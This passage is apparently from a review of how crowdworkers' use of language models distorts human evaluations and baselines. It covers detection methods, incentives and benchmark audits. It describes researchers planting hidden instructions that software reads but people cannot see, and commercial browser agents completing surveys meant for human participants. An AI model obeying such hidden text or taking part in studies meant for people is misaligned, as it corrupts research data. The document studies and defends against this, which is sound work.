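Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by recruiting 410 annotators on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. For each excerpt, annotators chose any labels that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", from a fixed list. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama, an open model from Meta. Five people labeled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

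When annotators worked without suggestions, a majority accepted 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority accepted 81% to 87%, depending on how the software displayed the suggestions. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and on 38% when the software had already highlighted them.

The suggestions also changed the conclusions a reader would draw about the community. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Among personal motives for vaccination, the label went from the rarest to tied for second most common.

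The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because the human labels had become more like the models' labels, not because the models had improved.

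If annotators consulted a different model from the one being evaluated, the problem would be smaller but probably would not disappear. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against unaided people. The two models therefore shared some labeling tendencies that people did not, so a model may look more human than it is even when annotators consult another developer's chatbot.

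The usual measures of data quality don't reveal this. Annotators who saw suggestions failed comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't, and most groups reported more confidence in their answers. Agreement between annotators also rises when they all see the same suggestions. Researchers normally treat high agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but here some of it comes from the shared suggestions.

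The experiment showed suggestions to everyone in a group, whereas in an ordinary study only some participants consult a model. But a few can be enough to change the majority label. Suppose each unaided annotator has a 20% chance of choosing a certain label. At least three of five will choose it about 6% of the time. If one of the five copies a model that always suggests that label, the chance of a majority rises to about 18%, and if three copy it, the label always gets a majority.

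A few copied answers matter less when researchers report average agreement instead of a majority vote. If a model agrees with unaided raters on 65% of comparisons and a fifth of raters copy its choices, measured agreement rises to 72%. If only 1% copy them, it rises to 65.35%, a negligible difference. Circularity is therefore a serious problem mainly when many participants consult a model or when researchers supply the suggestions.

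### When assistance is allowed

Help from a model can also improve labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI asked annotators to judge which of two responses was better and used their judgements to select training data for reward models. The annotators could use search engines and language models, but they could not rely entirely on a model and remained responsible for the final decision. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and for code they had a language model run the program and check whether it worked.

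To see whether this helped, the researchers had the same annotators work under three conditions, then trained reward models on the results and averaged each model's scores on several benchmarks. The average was 71.0 before this training. It rose to 71.4 with data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when the annotators also had model-written guidance on what to look for in each response, and to 74.2 when they had the full set of rules and tools.

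Each condition used different comparisons, which could have affected the results. The researchers checked this beforehand and found that the three datasets produced scores within 0.6 points of each other. The full method's gain of 3.2 is therefore large enough to interpret, but the gain of 0.4 from unaided annotators is too small. In a related test, letting language models filter the data without human annotators improved the score by only 0.1.

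The results don't show how much of the gain came from language models, because the full method also included search engines and detailed rules. They also measure the trained reward model rather than the accuracy of the labels, and don't separate objective tasks from subjective ones. The tools probably helped most with facts and code, where an annotator can check an answer, and less with questions of taste, where there is nothing to look up.

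The annotators in the two studies also used models differently. Schroeder and colleagues showed people a finished answer to accept or reject, whereas the Skywork annotators had to investigate each comparison and could use a model as one of their tools. An annotator who asks a chatbot to run a program learns whether it works, instead of learning only which program the chatbot would pick as better.

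Lin argues that researchers should decide whose thinking they want to study, since a person working with AI may sometimes be the right subject. For example, if a developer wants to know whether professional programmers can find errors in a model's code, and those programmers use AI assistants at work, banning the assistants would make the study less realistic. But if the developer wants to know which of two chatbots people find friendlier, a rater who asks a third chatbot hasn't given the human judgment the study needs.

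Many cases fall between these two. Janet Xu distinguishes between using AI to express an opinion one already has and borrowing its description of what people think. Sehgal and colleagues similarly did not count a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had only translated or edited the participant's own answer. Such help may make a non-native speaker's written answer more accurate, but it would still spoil a study of how people write.

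Researchers who allow assistance should record which model each participant used and for what. Otherwise, they can't tell whether some raters asked the system under evaluation to rate its own output.

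## Preventing and detecting language model use

Researchers can discourage participants from using a language model, or try to identify afterwards who did. These aims partly conflict, because some measures that make model use harder also remove evidence of it.

### Requests and obstacles

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested both requests not to use language models and obstacles to using them. It repeated the summarizing task from the group's early estimate on Mechanical Turk, this time on Prolific in July 2023. In a first study, 161 participants received no instructions about language models. Using a classifier, the researchers estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were model-written, depending on how they combined its scores.

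The second study randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups. The instructions contained no request about AI, an indirect request to summarize in one's own words, or a direct request not to use language models. Participants saw the abstract as ordinary text, saw it as an image, or could not copy and paste. The study's preprint, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gives the classifier's estimate for every group.

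| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate from about 28% to 16%. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered it by about 6 percentage points and each obstacle by 7 or 8. The indirect request lowered it by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms, because in the first study the classifier labeled 9% of the summaries written without copying and pasting as model-written.

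The direct request may also have made people less honest. Used alone, it lowered the classifier's estimate of language model use only from 28% to 24%, but the share of participants who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 16% to 3%. The other groups did not show this pattern consistently. Still, only 11 of the 31 people whose submissions showed strong signs of ChatGPT, such as text pasted from its web page, admitted using it.

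Obstacles probably work by making a language model less convenient to use. Across all groups, people who admitted using one finished 22% faster than the others, but the researchers found no significant time saving in the groups with obstacles. The image obstacle is probably less effective today, since ChatGPT gained the ability to read images two months after the experiment.

Prevention may reduce the quality of answers. Summaries that the classifier labeled model-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for those it labeled human. The direct request lowered the share of key terms kept by 5.8%. The drop was similar among summaries labeled human, so having fewer model-written summaries doesn't fully explain it. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. The obstacles had no significant effect on quality.

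Prolific says that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted responses by more than 60%, according to *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide from WULab, a university laboratory in Vienna. The direct request alone achieved a much smaller reduction in this experiment. Rilla and colleagues also warn that drawing attention to AI, as such a request does, can make participants suspicious, which matters if a study needs them to believe that the partner they are talking to is human.

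### Xu and Malkin's five surveys

The summarizing task was unusually tempting to hand to a model. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin instead used a survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They recruited 250 Americans in July and August 2025.

They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere, counting only passages of at least ten words. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who said at the end that they had used AI. They did not flag participants for a single copy or paste, because 31% of participants did one or the other at least once.

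| Survey | Platform | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, with a request to avoid AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 84% |
| 5 minutes, pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27%, judged by hand |

Four people used a language model without the request not to, and none did with it, but these numbers are too small to show that the request prevents model use. If four people would use a model regardless of the request, and chance alone decides which of two groups of 50 they join, all four will end up in the group without the request about 6% of the time. Finding no model use among 50 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The request is still worth including because it takes little effort and makes the rule clear.

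The request may also stop some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial browser agents attempt the surveys. Without the request, Claude's agent completed the five-minute survey in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's in 21. With the request, Claude's agent refused every time and Perplexity's completed 7. Google's Gemini agent refused in all conditions. The agents disclosed that they were AI in 61 of 63 completed surveys, so a question about AI use may identify agents even though people often deny using AI. No one in the three Prolific groups admitted using a model.

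When researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, fewer participants seemed to use a model, but 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend that researchers allow pasting and record it. But a bare "yes" is easy to find and exclude, while a fluent chatbot answer is harder. The restriction may have exposed participants who were already careless rather than made anyone careless. It might also work better on a platform with more conscientious participants.

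Nobody knows which of the flagged participants used a model. Xu and Malkin had hoped to learn this from a pilot in which they told some of 88 students to use one and others not to, but the students behaved too differently from online participants. The researchers then developed their rules by inspecting the survey data, so the rules probably fit the survey's participants better than they would fit new ones.

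Flagged and unflagged participants are also hard to compare because they came mostly from different platforms. Of the 46 people flagged in the four groups that could paste, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Flagged participants did worse on a reading comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91%), although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. These participants may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But the gap could also reflect the generally poorer quality of Mechanical Turk participants.

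### What detectors examine

Detection methods differ in the evidence they use, and this determines whether they can help in an evaluation where people only click.

| Method | Evidence | Use for choices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Wording of written answers | None |
| Human reader | Wording of written answers | None |
| Activity log | Typing, copying and pasting | Limited, though copying a question can leave a trace |
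| Added test questions | Answers that differ between people and models | Good for full automation, weak for occasional help |
| Comparison with peers and a model | Patterns across a participant's choices | Promising when each person judges many items |

Researchers often summarize a detector's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen model-written response a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

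#### Text classifiers and readers

The best commercial classifiers do well on ordinary prose. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that one of these, Pangram, was the only tool tested that could keep false alarms at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research summary, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Two other commercial products, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, struggled with very short samples, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

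Survey answers are often very short. The test passages ranged from about 1,000 words to fewer than 50, and Chicago Booth notes that the shorter ones tended to be harder to classify. On one open-ended question in Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer was 12 words among unflagged participants and 31 among flagged ones, so most answers would be in the shortest group, which tended to be the hardest to classify.

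*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six non-commercial classifiers on real survey answers from before 2020 and model-written versions of them. The best classifier for each survey had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.93 when a model had written the whole answer, but only between 0.64 and 0.74 when a model had polished a person's own answer. Failing to detect polished answers may do little harm in a study of opinions, because these answers kept the person's meaning.

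Existing classifiers failed more seriously on AI agents that imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey. Even the best classifier in each test averaged only 0.61. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.75 by analyzing all of a respondent's answers together, including how much their lengths varied. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of people, the new method caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best existing classifiers. It needs several open-ended answers per person, so it doesn't work for surveys with a single comment box.

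Asking a general chatbot whether an answer is AI-generated can produce many false positives. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) tested this on answers from four studies conducted before 2022, when few people had access to language models. GPT-3.5 flagged about 6% of these answers, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%. Any research group with survey data from before 2022 can run the same test before relying on a detector.

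Human readers and classifiers often disagree. In one survey described in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), researchers read all 128 responses and found 9 suspicious, while a detector rated 12 as certainly AI-generated, including 9 that the researchers had judged legitimate. In another survey, the detector could not process 47 legitimate responses because of their length. Nobody can tell whether the readers or the detector did better without knowing who wrote the answers.

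Two readers in Xu and Malkin's study considered 11 of the participants flagged by the copy-and-paste rules legitimate, and suspected six others whom the rules had missed. Reading the answers takes little time when a study has only a few hundred short ones. But the result depends on who reads them, because people who often use language models are much better at recognizing model-written text.

#### Typing and pasting records

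A log of typing and pasting shows how the text reached the page. If a 100-word answer appears after ten keystrokes, the participant did not type it there. Asher and colleagues argue that such logs give researchers evidence they can verify, unlike an impression of someone's style. But the logs don't show where pasted text came from, so someone who drafts answers in another program and pastes them in will look similar to someone who pastes from a chatbot.

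Other activity is less informative. Xu and Malkin tried flagging people who left the survey's browser tab at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main rules for 80% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%. Flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes to finish, compared with six for others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fast completion is therefore a poor sign of model use, even if it indicates inattention.

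Software can also judge whether typing looks human. *Humanly* (2026) describes a detector that does this for writing tasks and compares it with language models that read the activity logs. The comparison shows how hard it is to catch automated typing without falsely accusing people. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 90% of automated typing but wrongly flagged 5.9% of people, while GPT-5.1 flagged no people but caught only 15%.

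#### Added questions

Some questions can help detect model use because people and models tend to answer them differently. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the 153 others. Such an answer suggests model use but doesn't prove it, since a person may also choose a scientist such as Alan Turing.

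Another method is to hide an instruction that people can't see but software may read. In Rilla and colleagues' main study, 16 participants (about 1.6%) followed such an instruction. Only two of them also scored low on a commercial bot test, although 2.7% of all participants did, so the two checks mostly flagged different people. A hidden instruction can also reach honest participants who use screen readers, so researchers should check that it doesn't exclude them.

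### Detection when participants only click

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) describes a test of 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, all answered with a choice or a number. In one, people predict the next color in a roulette game after a run of blue. A classifier looks for combinations of answers typical of people or models, so individual answers don't have to be right or wrong.

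The researchers compared 914 Prolific participants with 12 language models and with the answering part of Westwood's survey-taking agent. Each test used a model excluded from the classifier's training data. The average AUC was 0.993, and almost exactly the same with only the three most informative questions. At a setting that caught 95% of the models' responses, the full test wrongly flagged 1.3% of people. In stricter tests on the newest models, the false alarm rate reached 3.2% for some versions.

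These results are excellent for responses that come entirely from a model, but the study did not test people who answer some questions themselves and consult a chatbot for others. Someone could answer the bias questions unaided and then ask a chatbot which of two replies is better. The test would correctly classify the bias answers as human, but it would not detect the chatbot's use in the comparison.

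The false-alarm rate may also differ for other participants. Everyone in the sample spoke English as a first language, and the researchers excluded 43 people who took more than 15 minutes. Professional respondents may have seen some of these well-known questions before, which could make their answers less typical of people in general.

Participants' votes can also provide evidence of language model use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for information in a participant's choices that a language model's answers don't contain. Simple agreement with other participants doesn't reliably show that someone did the work themselves, because people who copy the same model also agree with each other.

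One method first collects a language model's answers to the items participants answer, then groups the items by the model's answer and compares participants within each group. A participant earns points when their answer matches others' answers to the same item and loses points when it matches others' answers to different items.

Suppose a language model prefers reply A in every comparison in a group. Careful people choose A 95% of the time in half of these comparisons and 45% of the time in the other half, or 70% overall. Two careful people agree 70.5% of the time when they vote on the same comparison, but only 58% of the time when one person's vote is matched with the other's vote on a different comparison. The difference of 12.5 points is a careful person's score, and it shows that their votes respond to the particular replies. A participant who copies the model always chooses A and so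 agrees with a careful person 70% of the time in both cases, which gives a score of zero.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers by people recruited through Prolific. They replaced some participants with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The method's average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four simpler methods. Those methods were also less dependable. Each had an AUC of 0.45 or lower in a tenth of the simulated crowds, meaning that it tended to rate honest participants in those crowds as less reliable than cheaters.

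The new method still gave some of the original participants lower scores than the average cheater. These participants may have had difficult items or unusual tastes, or may already have been cheating. The method works best when the researcher's model resembles the one participants consult. Participants in this dataset judged about 180 comparisons each, and the method would probably be much less reliable if they had judged only 20 or 25.

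In a short preference study, no tested method reliably detects a participant who asks a chatbot about a few of the comparisons. Prevention therefore matters more than in studies with written answers.

### When most flags are wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of model users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other participants it does not flag. The probability that a flagged participant used a model also depends on how common model use is, so researchers cannot calculate it from sensitivity and specificity alone.

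Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and 10,000 people take part.

| Share who used a model | Users flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |

If 1% of participants used a model, as in the chat histories from Prolific, more than two thirds of the people flagged did not use one. If 30% did, as in the summarizing task, nearly all the flags are correct. The same detector score can therefore justify excluding someone from one study but not from another.

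Even the cognitive-bias test has this problem. Suppose 1% of respondents are models and the test catches 95% of them. About 42% of its flags are then correct if it wrongly flags 1.3% of people, and about 23% if it wrongly flags 3.2%.

Researchers can reduce false accusations by setting a maximum false positive rate before choosing a detector, as Jabarian and Imas propose. At their strict limit of 0.5%, if the detector catches 90% of model use and 1% of participants use a model, about 65% of flags would be correct.

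Requiring two signs of model use helps more, if the detectors' errors are independent. If two detectors each had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and only 1% of participants used a model, 95% of the people flagged by both would be model users. Together, the detectors would still catch 81% of model users. In practice, errors often overlap. An honest person who drafts a polished answer in another program might trigger both a paste rule and a text classifier.

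### Estimating how many people used a model

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge individuals can still help to estimate the overall share of model users. The earlier formula for AI agents corrected for false alarms but assumed that the test caught every agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, also allows for missed cases:

estimated share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

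If the detector in the example flags 8% of participants, the estimate is (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 6.8%. If it flags 2.88%, the estimate is 1%, as in the first row of the table. Veselovsky and colleagues made a similar adjustment for their classifier's errors, which raised their first estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

When few people use a model, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 95% instead of 98%, a flag rate of 8% implies that only 3.5% of people used a model. If the specificity is 92%, false alarms could explain every flag. A flag rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative estimate, which is no evidence of model use.

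The correction is nearly useless with a weak detector. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best existing classifiers caught 12% of the imitating agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. Such a classifier would flag 5.0% of responses if no one used an agent and 5.7% if a tenth of participants did. In a study of a few hundred people, chance would hide that difference.

Researchers also have to measure both rates on responses like their own. They can measure specificity on old answers to similar questions, but sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on how participants use the model. A sensitivity rate measured on fully generated essays doesn't apply to people who ask for help with one sentence.

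### What researchers do in practice

In their June 2026 community survey, Velutharambath and colleagues asked the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written responses how they recognized them. The most common signs were writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people. Only five had used automated detectors. Relying on speed is consistent with the summarizing experiment, where people who admitted using a model were faster, but not with Xu and Malkin's survey.

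Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some model use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from bots. Attention checks are poorly suited to this, since language models pass most of them. Five of the ten researchers who took no precautions had not known what to do.

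After finding suspicious responses, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded some of them, 12 kept some with a label, 11 set some aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without special treatment. Researchers could give more than one answer. Seventeen researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against workers.

Researchers disagree about whether participants' use of AI is a problem. Of 120 researchers who described when it would be acceptable in crowdsourcing, 14 said never. About half accepted it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar or looking up facts. Participants may therefore find that the rules differ between studies or aren't stated, which is another reason for researchers to state theirs clearly.

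### Consent, payment and wrongful rejection

Recording keystrokes can capture private information, including text that people type and then delete. Xu and Malkin disclosed in their consent form that they would record participants' network addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. This disclosure is fair to participants, but it may have discouraged some of them from using a model, so the rate of model use could be higher in an unmonitored survey.

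WULab advises researchers to record only information about the input, such as whether someone typed or pasted it, and to check that any use of IP addresses complies with European data protection law. Recording participants' screens would give stronger evidence, but Xu and Malkin recommend it only as a last resort. Screen recording could also change who agrees to take part, as the request for names and addresses did in Pew's survey.

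Researchers can exclude a response and still pay for it. In the example with a 1% base rate, the detector flags 288 of 10,000 people, 198 of them wrongly. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 per person for their shorter survey. At that rate, withholding payment from everyone flagged would save only $360 of a total of $12,500 and would deny 198 honest people their wages. Xu and Malkin paid everyone and told participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their payment.

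A rejection can also make someone ineligible for future work. Two wrongful rejections lower the approval rating of a newcomer with 20 submissions to 90%, below the 95% that many studies require. Researchers who intend to reject work should therefore state the rule in advance and have a person review each flag, as WULab recommends. They should also give the participant a chance to explain. A keystroke record is more useful for this than a classifier's score because the participant can respond to a specific claim, such as that 80 words appeared at once.

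## Human performance baselines

A human performance baseline needs stricter conditions than a preference study because it is the standard against which researchers judge an AI system. A participant who asks a chatbot for help changes that standard, whereas in a preference study they replace one opinion among many. Researchers have to say which people the baseline represents, give participants the same task as the AI system, get them to try hard, and make sure they work without AI.

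### Which people, and under what conditions

A human baseline can come from almost any group of people. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. For *PsycheMME* (2026), which tests whether models understand social situations in videos, five annotators answered 300 questions each and got 85.27% right overall. Their individual scores ranged from 84.33% to 86.67%, but five similar annotators can't show what the public would score, however many questions they answer.

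*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, used a convenience sample of 30 adults, meaning people who were easy to recruit. The researchers used the sample to check that people could understand the tasks, not to estimate the ability of a population.

Participants in *StateSight* had no time limit and could zoom in on images. The rules prohibited AI systems, internet searches, calculators, collaboration and scratch drawings. The ban on drawing is debatable because it probably lowers the human score, while a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has something like scratch paper.

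### Why bonuses can backfire

People paid a flat fee have little financial reason to work hard on a difficult test, so researchers may add a bonus for correct answers. But the bonus also rewards people for asking a language model. Suppose a participant cares only about money and values time at 20 cents a minute. Guessing takes no time and gives the right answer 25% of the time. Careful work takes one minute and succeeds 70% of the time. Asking a model takes two minutes, because the participant has to retype the question, and succeeds 95% of the time. The table shows the expected gain per question, after subtracting the cost of time.

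| Bonus per correct answer | Guessing | Careful work | Asking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 7.5 cents | 1 cent | −11.5 cents |
| 60 cents | 15 cents | 22 cents | 17 cents |
| $1.00 | 25 cents | 50 cents | 55 cents |

Careful work pays best only if the bonus is between about 44 and 80 cents. If participants can get an answer from a model in one minute, no bonus makes careful work the best choice, because using the model takes no longer than careful work and gives the right answer more often. Slowing down model use therefore makes a bonus safer.

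This example exaggerates the problem, since most participants also care about honesty. But it fits the chat histories from Prolific, in which people used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. A prize for the highest scorers would be even riskier, because participants with outside help tend to score higher.

*AwarenessBench* told participants to work independently and paid $70 to those whose submissions passed its quality screens. Whether this payment encourages honest work depends on what the screens measure. If they check only whether answers look careful, a participant who uses a model can earn the money too.

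### What published baselines leave out

Wei and colleagues reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to assess 115 existing baselines. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan a new study, while they can still fix problems with recruitment or instructions.

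In the *HumanVQA* audit of visual benchmarks, 49 reports included a human baseline. Of these, 28 did not give the number of participants, only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but the reports don't include enough detail to check.

These details can determine whether a model appears to beat people. *HumanVQA* tested this with 960 two-choice questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and the question either before the image or only after it.

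The 100 online participants got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question. They got 81% right when they read the question first and had unlimited time to view the image. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored above the first human baseline, but only six scored above the second. Few benchmarks would limit people to 80 milliseconds, so this 14-point difference is probably larger than the typical error from an unreported protocol. But even with unlimited viewing time, showing the question first raised accuracy by 5 points.

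The number of answer options also matters. When the researchers gave another 33 people a subset of the questions with all their original options, usually about four, accuracy in the easiest condition fell from 74% to 58%. Most of that drop comes from guesses being right less often. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, about 47% knew the answer with two options and about 44% with the original ones. Comparing a person's score on two options with a model's score on four would still be badly misleading.

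*HumanVQA* could not reproduce some published baselines. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, its participants scored only 60.6% in their best condition, barely above chance, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. They saw images at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so some details were probably too small to see. A model that outscores people under these conditions may do so only because it had access to more image detail. The researchers recommend letting people zoom in on such images or stating that the display limited the human score.

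Inattention can't easily explain the low score. Of the 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight attention checks and the other 16 failed one or two. In the study with the original options, the researchers excluded one person whose median response time was a tenth of a second.

These checks would not catch a participant who asked a model, but the answers give some evidence that this was not widespread. On 18 questions, all eleven of the strongest models that read image and question together answered correctly, but at most half of the participants did. Such questions would be rare if many participants had copied a model's answers.

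### Chemical and biological evaluations

A missing or unsuitable baseline matters more when developers use the result to judge whether a model is dangerous. In chemical and biological evaluations, a score below that of human experts can serve as evidence that a model adds little risk. If the experts' score is too high because some of them used AI, a dangerous model could score below it and be judged low-risk.

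*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the participants and how they were recruited, report human performance statistics, explain how the human test differed from the AI test, and describe how they elicited the human performance. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a poor baseline can satisfy it if the description is complete.

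Some details could help someone misuse a model. *STREAM* recommends that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that third party.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. The reports predate the standard, so they show what developers disclosed without its guidance. The best-documented evaluation in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts include all the criteria, not only those on human baselines.

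The reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human experts' scores, but Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's report showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

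In one of these comparisons, however, the virology experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only a single answer, which is easier. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the single-answer format and 44% when it had to select every correct option, although the two tests also used slightly different questions. Some of a model's apparent lead over experts could come from the format, which is why *STREAM* asks developers to report differences between the human and AI tests.

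### Attention and model use in current baselines

#### GAIN

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compared how people and language models act when a company's rule conflicts with its business goal. In one scenario, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a feature its policy forbids. Participants could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior.

Seven crowdworkers judged each of the 1,200 scenarios. They had to be at least 23 years old and have work experience. They received the same instructions as the models but only clicked a button, while the models also wrote an explanation. The researchers added dummy scenarios that told crowdworkers which action to choose, and excluded everyone who failed these checks. But a crowdworker who pasted every scenario into a chatbot would probably pass them.

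The main finding probably holds despite both threats. People broke the rule in 10.9% of the basic scenarios and in 20.1% of those that offered them a personal benefit, such as a bonus or promotion. Random clickers would break the rule a third of the time in both kinds of scenario, so a constant share of them can't explain the increase. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss rarely broke the rule for personal benefit (0.6% to 4.0%), so copying answers from a similar model would have made people look more obedient than they are. If a tenth of the answers came from a model that broke the rule 2% of the time, the true human rate in the personal-benefit scenarios would be about 22%.

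The low agreement between participants (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) is harder to interpret. Kawarada and colleagues take it as evidence that the scenarios are real dilemmas, and a separate group of three crowdworkers rated them as fairly difficult. But careless answers also reduce agreement, and the researchers did not report repeating any scenarios to help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement.

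#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a much more controlled baseline. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The organization tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a center in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and could not use external tools. This controlled setting is the most direct protection against model use in any of these baselines.

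A bonus can distort effort even when participants can't ask a model for help. ARC Prize Foundation paid participants $115 to $140 for the session and another $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones to attempt more of the easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and thinks they misunderstood the incentive, but looking for easy games is also a sensible way to earn $5 bonuses in limited time.

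The baseline also describes successful players rather than typical ones. Ten people tried each game, and the benchmark included only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only a fifth of people can finish has a 62% chance of meeting the two-person requirement.

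For each level of a game, the organization excludes the people who failed and ranks the rest by how few actions they took. If four or five people completed the level, the third-best result becomes the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. An ordinary person could also score well below 100% by this measure.

This high standard is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether AI can learn new tasks as efficiently as people can. It doesn't change the conclusion about the models available when the benchmark was released in March 2026, which scored 0.5% or less. But a future model could fall short of the baseline and still outperform most people who try the games.

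Benchmarks used in the same paper can define human performance differently. *VISTA* (2026), for example, reports results on two sets of games, *ARC-AGI-3* and AI GameStore. The AI GameStore baseline comes from 106 people on Prolific, and *VISTA* uses the median score of everyone who played each game. Matching that baseline means equaling a typical player, while matching the *ARC-AGI-3* baseline means equaling a typical successful player.

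#### Humanity's First Exam

Some benchmarks rely on the idea that their questions are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how reliably models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Reviewers accepted a question only if they judged that people could easily solve it without special knowledge. At least one of five AI models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

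That procedure is good for finding surprising AI failures, but it makes a direct comparison with people harder because the researchers chose the questions partly for their difficulty to models. Choosing questions because some person had got them wrong would make people look worse in the same way.

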